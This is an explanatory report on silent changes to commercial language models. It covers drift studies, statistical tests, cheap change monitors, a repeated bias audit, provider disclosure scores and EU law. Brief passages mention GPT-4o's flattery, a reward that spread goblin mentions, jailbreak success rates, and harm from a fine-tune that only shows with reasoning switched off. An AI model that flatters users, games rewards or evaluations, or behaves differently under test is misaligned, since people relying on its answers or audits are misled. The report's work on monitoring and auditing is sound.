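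Frequent mentions of goblins are much less harmful than praise for an eating disorder, and few developers would think to test for them. But OpenAI had learned in 2025 that a reward can change behaviour far beyond its purpose, and it again relied on users and employees to notice the problem. When it withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.5 was already training on data that contained many goblins. This time employees spotted the problem as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Users found the instruction shortly after the release, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, and OpenAI then published an explanation and a command for restoring the goblin references.

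## Repeating the same test after a language model has changed

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers knew that the models had changed and wanted to find out how. GPT-4's results changed a great deal:

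| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime (1,000 questions) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts the "happy numbers" in a range, a puzzle about sums of squared digits (500) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gives an opinion in a survey (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that passes its tests exactly as delivered (50) | 52.0% | 10.0% |
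| Answers questions that require several Wikipedia passages | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers questions from the US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. For example, its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some of GPT-4's changes were probably deliberate improvements. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak to the sensitive questions, GPT-4's March version answered 78% of them and its June version answered 31%.

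### Lost ability or changed habits?

An early version of the paper spread widely online, and many people took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper didn't show that GPT-4 had lost any ability. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for an update. Fine-tuning costs less and happens more often, and it affects which abilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. A model may therefore answer the same prompt differently after an update because its behavior has changed, even if it has kept the same abilities.

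In the early version of the prime-number test, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing, with opposite default answers.

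Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, which produced the figures in the table. In June, GPT-4 recognised 499 of the 500 composites but only about 12 of the 500 primes, as Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation predicts. Its 84% score in March is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because someone could score about the same by calling every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 composite and every other number prime. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of them end in one of those digits. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so none of theirs do.

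This match doesn't prove that GPT-4 only looked at the last digit. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. But in another answer the model wrongly claimed that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3, and Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that it tended to list the possible divisors without dividing by them. The test is weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever recognise primes, and therefore that it lost the ability.

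The code test had a similar problem. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made the program fail when the researchers ran the whole answer. When they ran only the code, its success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. On the Wikipedia questions, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read, so part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% came from better formatting.

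Chen and colleagues reply that failing to follow instructions is itself a harmful change, since they had asked for code only. They also found that GPT-4 followed a request to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. This would break a program that expects lower-case letters, though a human reader would hardly notice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can hurt users as much as a real loss of ability, particularly businesses that have built products on the API.

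### When is a difference larger than chance?

Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly in one month and 250 of 500 in another. The usual test divides the difference between the two success rates by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in the two months (0.6 and 0.5), $p$ is the combined rate (0.55), and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions. This gives $z \approx 3.2$. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur less than twice in a thousand comparisons. With the same success rates but only 50 questions each month, $z$ is 1.0, and a difference that large would occur by chance almost a third of the time.

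The smaller test doesn't show that the model stayed the same, either, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 29 points to a gain of 9.

Chen and colleagues used only 50 coding problems. The drop in code that worked as delivered, from 26 programs to 5, has a $z$ of 4.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in working code after the clean-up, from 26 to 35, has a $z$ of 1.8, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, so GPT-4 may have become a better programmer, but this test doesn't establish it.

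The formula treats the two months as if they had used different questions. When the questions are the same, the test can be more sensitive, because only questions whose result changed carry information. If $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points and 12.2% of its answers changed. So at most about 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most about 4.0% from wrong to right. Distinguishing this drop from chance would take about 270 questions under the paired formula and about 570 under the unpaired one.

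Asking each question several times averages out some of the variation in a model's answers, but repeated answers don't count as new questions. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 500 answers then carry about as much information as $500/(1+9\times0.5)$, or 91, independent ones. A tester who treats all 500 as independent will underestimate the standard error and can mistake noise for change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an estimate by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would reduce a $z$ of 3.2 to between 1.3 and 1.9.

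Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the tester compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 2.8% of its answers when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice, whereas 27% changed between the March and June versions.

The 2026 paper *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that businesses retest a model at every update, and describes a small manual trial. In the trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day but failed a security test on the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure was the cause, but without repeated attempts on each day, ordinary variation in the model's output is just as good an explanation.

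Testing many things at once also produces false alarms. If a model hasn't changed and a tester makes nine independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The Holm correction reduces this chance by multiplying the smallest $p$-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. The correction makes real changes harder to detect, so checking nine things requires more data than checking one.

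A test can also miss a change in a model because of the settings it is run with. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to his safety questions were no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice. When he switched off its step-by-step reasoning, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. He tested only two small models and changed them on purpose, so commercial models may behave differently. But providers also alter reasoning settings, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code, and an evaluation at one setting may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at another.

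### Detecting a change from the first word

Researchers who get a different result from the same snapshot have to guess why. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with AI agents that used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as an evaluator. The evaluator strongly affected the agents in eight runs in May 2026 but had no effect in another eight in June. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large for chance, but a score of exactly zero in every run might also come from a fault in the experimenters' own software.

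A separate monitor could have helped to decide between the two. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a very cheap one. It relies on APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this ten times.
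2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's log probability in both sets, and take the mean absolute difference between the averages.
4. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups many times, and count how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

This works because almost any change to a model slightly alters the probabilities it gives every token, even after a prompt as short as "x". The shuffling accounts for the small fluctuations that occur on busy servers when the model hasn't changed.

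The researchers tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. It distinguished altered copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.915, and running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A test with 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

They then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. One of those served the GPT-4o snapshot from the experiment with agents, although the monitoring took place in 2025. The team set a high threshold to avoid false alarms but had no independent record of the changes, so the error rate in actual use is unknown. Two providers didn't answer the team's questions. Two others, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

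Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach returned log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with a tie its answer varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

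To find prompts for which a model's top tokens are tied, the user sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. She then sends five of these 50 times each and records which tokens appear. Later tests need only three answers per prompt. If a prompt that used to get different tokens now always gets the same one, the tie may have broken.

Three answers to one prompt are not enough to show that a model has changed, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to answer with either of two tokens will repeat the same one three times a quarter of the time. It will do this on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand tests. In practice, B3IT averages the differences across prompts. It detected altered models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly tests would cost about $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also needed only the model's text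 output reached an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year.

B3IT flagged changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints in 23 days. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes: the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model. The method doesn't work everywhere, because the team found suitable prompts at only 78% of the 131 endpoints it searched, and some APIs hide the first words of a model's reasoning.

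Both methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may make no practical difference, and neither identifies the cause of a change. *You've Changed* (2025), which presents another method based on generated text, argues that detecting a change is still useful because developers whose product suddenly misbehaves then know where to look first. Auditors can also use these methods to decide when to repeat a more expensive test.

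### An investment audit, repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a preprint from November, examines what happens to an audit when the model changes. In a simulated venture fund, language models read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which suggested a gender and an origin. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology as non-elite.

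Each model judged 216 profiles 25 times each, so a full run took 5,400 calls. Facchini audited four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again in October 2026, this time running each model with each of six different pitches. The audits took 248,400 calls in total over 13 months.

By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated snapshot, was still available under its original name. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both rounds, but the model's pattern of preferences had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a 0.30 standard deviation advantage for French names over white American names disappeared.

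Facchini tested nine such preferences. Together they differed between the two years ($p = 0.005$), but no single change was significant after the Holm correction when the analysis treated the 36 founder names as the independent units. For the elite advantage, the corrected $p$-value was 0.029 with calls treated as independent and 0.585 with names treated as independent. The second figure is more appropriate for conclusions about founders in general, since a model may favor or disfavor a particular name.

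The evidence that this snapshot changed is moderate. A repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same elite advantage as in September 2026, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation. But one repeat can't show how much results normally vary, and the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered. Facchini also formed the main hypotheses after seeing the data from the first two rounds.

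Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a clearer example. Its elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same, and the difference held after the correction. In October the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18 minutes, so the way Anthropic served the model may have changed during the test.

### Why the bias lasts longer than the audit

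All ten models that Facchini tested favoured elite founders on the original pitch, in all 16 runs. With six pitches, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that models share this preference because they learn from similar records of past investments, which tended to favour such founders. It is debatable whether the preference is unfair, since an elite degree might predict success. The study uses the preference because it is large and easy to measure.

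Its size varied much more. This table compares each model audited in 2025 with the one its provider offered as a successor a year later:

| Provider | Elite advantage, 2025 model | Elite advantage, 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 (0.47 standard deviations) | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (0.42) | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (0.24) | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (0.23) | €19,691 (0.51) |

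An auditor's choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. The advantage at Mistral fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's investments varied less. At OpenAI, the advantage rose in euros but fell in standard deviations.

DeepSeek's new model also favoured elite founders in a different way. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the new one 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the elite founders' advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an audit of the amounts alone would have shown a large improvement.

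Suppose a regulator had banned any tool with an elite advantage above €40,000. A fund using DeepSeek's old model would have passed in 2025 and failed a year later, after moving to the successor. An audit figure can therefore become outdated when a tool's model changes, even though the bias it measured persists.

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider runs it differently, for example with new safety filters, hardware or default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model or redirects its name to a different one. On October 8, 2026, for instance, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

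The distinction is useful mainly because providers usually give a date for product drift. Google recorded its redirect in a public changelog. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that may affect answers, but gives no dates. An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell the two kinds of drift apart, and Facchini doesn't claim to know which one affected gpt-4.1. Abraham and Bucknall examine whether providers' disclosures would let outsiders find out.

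### Should auditors test whole classes of models?

Facchini first proposes auditing a class of models, such as a provider's successive releases, instead of one model. The results are a good reason to do this when a bias is known and widespread. Ten models from five providers favoured elite founders, so a fund should assume that the next one will too, unless a test shows otherwise.

A class audit is much less useful for ruling out a fault in a model. If ten earlier models had shown no bias, the share of biased models in the class could still be as high as 26%, even if the ten were independent, which models from one provider are not. A new release may also have a fault that none of its predecessors had. A class audit gives only a rough idea of the size of a bias, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations on the original pitch. An auditor can use it to decide what to test for, but an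 employer or fund still needs a test of the model it uses.

### A yearly deadline or a new audit after each change?

The second proposal is to repeat an audit whenever the model changes. New York City instead sets a time limit. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use AI tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, and they can use the result as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested simulated investments, not hiring tools, so the study doesn't show that any particular New York audit is out of date. But some hiring tools may rely on a provider's language model, and employers that use them don't control when the model changes.

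Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in the endpoints they monitored, or roughly 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, about 42% of endpoints will go a year without one. On average, the latest audit will describe an earlier version of the model for about a third of the year if audits are yearly, and about a tenth if they are quarterly. The rate may be quite wrong for hiring tools, since most of the changes affected open-weight models, and many may have had no effect on bias. The team found no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is consistent with any rate up to about 0.43 a year.

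Repeating the audit after a change would be more efficient if companies reliably announced changes. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies and found no contract that promised a stable model or notice of changes. OpenAI's documentation promises six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, but OpenAI gave only three months for gpt-4.1. Mistral did the same with its 2025 model. Both notices would still have left time for a new audit before retirement. Unannounced changes, like the possible one to Claude Fable 5.1, would not have triggered an audit.

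Facchini also wants every API response to name the model that produced it. This would expose a redirect like Google's but not version drift, since the model name in Claude Fable 5.1's responses was the same in both months.

Cheap monitors could fill part of this gap. An employer, or the company that sells it the hiring tool, could run B3IT every hour, repeat a small part of the audit after each alarm, and run the full audit only if the short test found a difference. Facchini calculates that a full run of 5,400 calls is enough to detect a change of 0.10 standard deviations in the elite advantage, if every call counts as independent. Detecting a change twice that size would take about a quarter as many calls.

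But an employer has little reason to monitor a model for changes when finding one can only create work and legal trouble. Unless the law also sets a deadline, an employer that never looks for changes will never have to repeat its audit. New York's yearly deadline would therefore still be useful as the maximum time between audits, with an earlier audit whenever the provider announces a new model or a monitor detects a change that affects the results.

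## Whether outsiders can tell which version was evaluated

Anyone relying on the safety tests an AI company publishes for a model needs to know whether the company tested the same version that now answers users. Models with nearly the same name can behave differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay markers, found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 shifted marks for Brazilian exam essays by an average of 133 points, or two thirds of a grading step on each of the exam's five criteria. The earlier change from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 had shifted them by 45 points in the opposite direction.

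Anthropic gave those versions different names, so users could at least see that there was more than one. Abraham and Bucknall examined how much outsiders can find out in general. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, rates nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers.

### Twenty-nine questions

The 29 questions for providers cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducible answers and outside monitoring. Most are yes-or-no questions worth one point. For example, a provider earns a point if it repeats its safety evaluation after an update, and another if its terms allow benchmarking (testing a model on a standard set of tasks). Questions answered with a number of days, such as how much notice a provider gives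 before retiring a model, are worth up to three points. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for a provider without a chatbot.

Abraham and Bucknall accepted only evidence that any outsider could check, such as public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses. They recorded the source, date and exact passage behind each score. When no provider earned a point on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. Under their strict definitions, a company that says its chatbot runs "GPT-5" gets no credit for disclosing the version, because that name covers a whole product line. A zero means only that outsiders can't verify something, and the company may still do it internally.

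| Provider | Total score | Points for safety evaluations (of 7) | Terms allow benchmarking, on Abraham and Bucknall's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 of 37 | 4 | no |
| Cohere | 22 of 35 | 3 | no |
| Anthropic | 20 of 37 | 5 | no |
| Google | 18 of 37 | 4 | no |
| xAI | 15 of 37 | 4 | no |
| Mistral | 15 of 37 | 0 | no |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 37 | 0 | yes |
| AI21 | 12 of 35 | 2 | yes |
| Meta | 8 of 37 | 4 | yes |

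A company's total score is a poor guide to whether outsiders can trace its safety evaluations to a particular model version. Meta came last but earned as many points for safety evaluations as OpenAI, which came first. The six questions about retiring models are worth up to 12 points, while the seven about safety evaluations are worth only up to 7. A company can therefore gain more points by promising long notice periods than by stating which snapshot it tested.

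One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence justified each score but didn't score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The paper is a preprint and has small inconsistencies. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine providers document changes in behaviour for each version, but their scores count three. They call Cohere the highest scorer, which is true of its percentage but not of its points. They also contradict themselves on whether claude-sonnet-4-6 is an alias.

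These slips don't affect the main finding, which comes from questions on which no provider scored any points. Meta's rank is less certain, because during parts of the study its API was available only as a preview or to people on a waiting list.

### The missing link between the test and the model

An outsider who wants to connect a model's answer to published safety results has to establish which model answered, which snapshot the provider evaluated and which content policy applied. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection the chain of custody, the legal term for the record showing that an item in court is the one the police collected.

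All nine providers offer versioned identifiers, and seven publish quantitative safety results, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Six compare their safety results with those of earlier versions. But only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and only in part. No provider lets outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. An API response may include a version name, but the provider supplies that name, and customers have nothing to check it against.

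In its system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model that customers use.

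It is harder to tell which version of GPT-5 was evaluated. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with scores for each category of unsafe content, but referred to the tested models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers can use a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI did not explain in the card how it relates to either model.

Suppose an auditor repeats some of the tests on the dated snapshot and gets more unsafe answers than OpenAI reported. OpenAI may have changed the model after testing it, evaluated a different snapshot, or used different filters. The auditor can't tell which, and she couldn't disprove a reply from OpenAI that she had tested the wrong model.

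No provider links its content policy to a model version either. This is probably the least serious gap. If a company keeps dated copies of its old policies, an outsider can work out which one applied on a given day, though not necessarily which one the company's evaluators used to decide what counted as unsafe.

### Ten models behind one name

DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat through its API since May 2024. The name is an alias that pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months, so a study that gives only this name could have tested any of the ten.

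DeepSeek listed the changes in its public release notes, so a reader who knows the date of a test can look up which release was probably tested. But DeepSeek earned no points for safety evaluations because it published no safety figures that meet the scorecard's definitions. Many figures are available for GPT-5, but the snapshot they came from is not stated.

Eight of the nine providers have a changelog, but these mainly record new models and prices. Three were scored as describing changes in how existing models behave, and two as flagging changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A regulator who finds a fault in a chatbot therefore can't tell whether products built on the API have the same fault.

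The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft applies content filters by default to the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, but OpenAI's own API does not have these filters. Together AI and Groq both host gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has made public. Together AI discloses that it runs the model in MXFP4, a compressed number format, while Groq doesn't disclose its format. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed the model for another 143 days.

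### What a hash would prove

One host, Replicate, lets outsiders identify and request a specific version. It labels each version with a hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file; if even one character of the file changes, so does the string. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can request the same version months later, whereas a request for deepseek-chat might by then go to a new model.

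Abraham and Bucknall argue that the lack of such identifiers elsewhere is a choice and not a technical necessity, since Replicate already provides them commercially. This seems right for models that a host stores as fixed files. The scorecard doesn't show Replicate's advantage, though, because Replicate and five others all scored three out of four on the questions for hosts.

A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version named by the hash, because she sees only the answers. She can run the model herself and compare its answers only if the weights are public.

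A hash also covers only the files that go into it. If OpenAI published a hash of GPT-5's weights, it could still change the system prompt, the filters or the router without changing the hash. A hash of Claude Sonnet 4's weights would not have revealed that Anthropic had misrouted requests.

A provider could include the system prompt and filter settings in the hash without publishing them, because recovering a long text from its hash is practically impossible. But even a trivial edit would then change the hash, so outsiders couldn't tell which changes mattered. If a router chose between several models, the provider would also have to attach the right hash to each answer.

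### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Without hashes, outsiders can still repeat a provider's published tests and compare the results. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of six of the nine providers as restricting this.

Cohere's API terms (Cohere, 2025) prohibit customers from using the service for benchmarking or to monitor its performance. Taken literally, this would rule out even the cheap hourly checks that Chauvin and colleagues developed to detect changes. Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022) include the same ban, and its marketplace terms (Cohere, 2026), updated in July, also ban benchmarking. Cohere can authorise research exceptions to its *Usage Policy*, but it is unclear whether these would lift a ban in a separate contract. Together AI, where Chauvin and colleagues detected the redirect of a Mistral model, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

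The other five providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit customers from using their services to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a restriction because a company could plausibly apply it to benchmarking. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 23, 2026, prohibit reverse engineering and building a competing product, but do not mention benchmarking. A university that publishes test results isn't building a competing product, so the figure of six is too high if it is meant to count providers that clearly prohibit independent tests.

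The uncertainty may still discourage researchers, because Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer has broken these rules, and can end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 did not list benchmarking among the prohibited uses either. It prohibited bypassing safety measures, which would seem to include testing jailbreaks, and using output to develop competing models. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's consumer terms from the same date prohibit extracting output automatically, so a researcher who wants 1,000 answers from ChatGPT itself, not the API, might have to collect them by hand.

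Abraham and Bucknall cite a dispute from the summer of 2025 to show that the risk is real. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking the rule against competing products. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is industry standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic agreed that such testing is standard and said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

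The dispute is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic objects to benchmarking. But it shows that the provider decides when testing becomes competition, and a graduate student would have much less bargaining power than OpenAI. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, which might be limited to non-commercial researchers who disclose their methods and notify the provider.

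### When should a provider announce a change?

Providers have some reasons not to announce every change. They may expect users to notice little difference, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist fixed disclosure rules because the rules would raise costs, lead to more audits and make quick changes harder. A company could also argue that details of a new safety filter would help people get around it, or that hundreds of trivial notices would hide the important ones. These are good arguments for keeping some details private, but a provider could still publish the date of each change and the part of the system it affected.

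Facchini found that contracts do little to ensure customers are told about updates. The closest provision is in OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, where the company promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces the functionality of its services, and allows them to leave. That promise would probably not cover a shift in bias or tone.

Instead of leaving providers to decide which changes are important, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

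| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal rate moves beyond a set limit, or the model gains a dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a filter, the router or the computing budget | Log the change within a fixed period |

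The component trigger would be the easiest to apply because it doesn't require any measurement. It would have covered the new system prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026. But a provider can't log a change it doesn't know it has made, so only the drift trigger could have exposed Anthropic's misrouted requests, and probably only at their peak. The drift trigger would have caught GPT-4o's flattery only if the fixed prompts included bad ideas for the model to praise.

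Abraham and Bucknall give no firm limits and acknowledge that providers might tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour on other prompts changed. Regulators could rotate the tests or let trusted outsiders keep some of them secret, which would make tuning harder but not impossible.

A series of small updates could also get around a limit, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a provider must repeat its evaluation when the refusal rate changes by 5 percentage points. If the provider compares each version only with the one before, four updates that each lower the rate by 3 points would lower it by 12 points without triggering a new evaluation. Comparing each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation would prevent this.

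A model's answers can also change without affecting its average score. *Where Did the Update Go?* (November 2026) gives the example of an update for medical questions that also changes a tenth of the model's answers to legal questions. If the new legal answers are right about as often as the old ones, an accuracy test won't reveal the change. The paper reports this pattern in medical and legal updates to its two main models and in ten publicly available fine-tuned models.

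It proposes that developers define in advance which questions an update may affect, and publish a hash of that definition. A developer then can't quietly widen the definition after seeing unwanted changes. An auditor can compare the old and new versions on questions outside the definition, allowing for the small differences that appear when the same model runs twice. The comparison would be much more informative than a general announcement that a model has improved. But the auditor needs access to both versions, and for a closed model only the provider can grant it.

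### What European law requires after a change

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, from the systems that companies build with them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model and the system may come from different providers, which have different duties. The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

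The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act therefore allows planned changes without a new assessment, much as the FDA does with its predetermined plans for medical devices.

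A recruitment company whose tool relies on an alias can't easily plan for changes to the underlying model, and may not know about them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, can't currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. By early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on behaviour that changes during use, and European standards bodies were still drafting most of the technical standards.

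Providers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds measures on monitoring and on reporting updates. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules depend on phrases such as "material change" without making clear how much a model's behaviour must change to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computation, which mainly concerns fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training, so it would never reach such a threshold.

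Outsiders can alert the authorities in several ways under the Act. Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation to complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if they are neither customers nor victims. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Article 89 lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. They must describe the relevant facts and name the provisions they believe the provider has broken, which may be difficult if they can't establish which version they were using. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

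Under the Act's original timetable, these provisions and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2026. By late 2026 the routes were only a few months old, which was too new to tell whether authorities act on outsiders' reports.

Complaints about high-risk systems will also have little legal force for some time. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a rejected job applicant can complain about a screening tool, but its provider doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

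## ChatGPT for Teens: an outside test that spanned a product update

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and app features that it turns on in ChatGPT for users it knows or believes to be between 13 and 17. It is not a separate model, so outsiders cannot request a snapshot of it through the API. To test it, they have to open teen accounts and use the app.

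Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute had already been using ChatGPT on teen accounts since July 13, and after the launch they ran the same prompts again. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on October 7, the institute rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safer.

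### Invented teenagers and a panel of psychiatrists

The testers ran about half of their more than 4,000 prompts before the launch, up to August 17, and the rest between August 25 and September 28. The Youth AI Safety Institute's researchers base their scenarios on expert advice, existing benchmarks and examples of real conversations between children, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. They then play teenagers ranging from curious to vulnerable. To test parental alerts, they invented four teenagers, each with a backstory, a crisis and instructions for how the conversation should develop. One was a 17-year-old who had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder.

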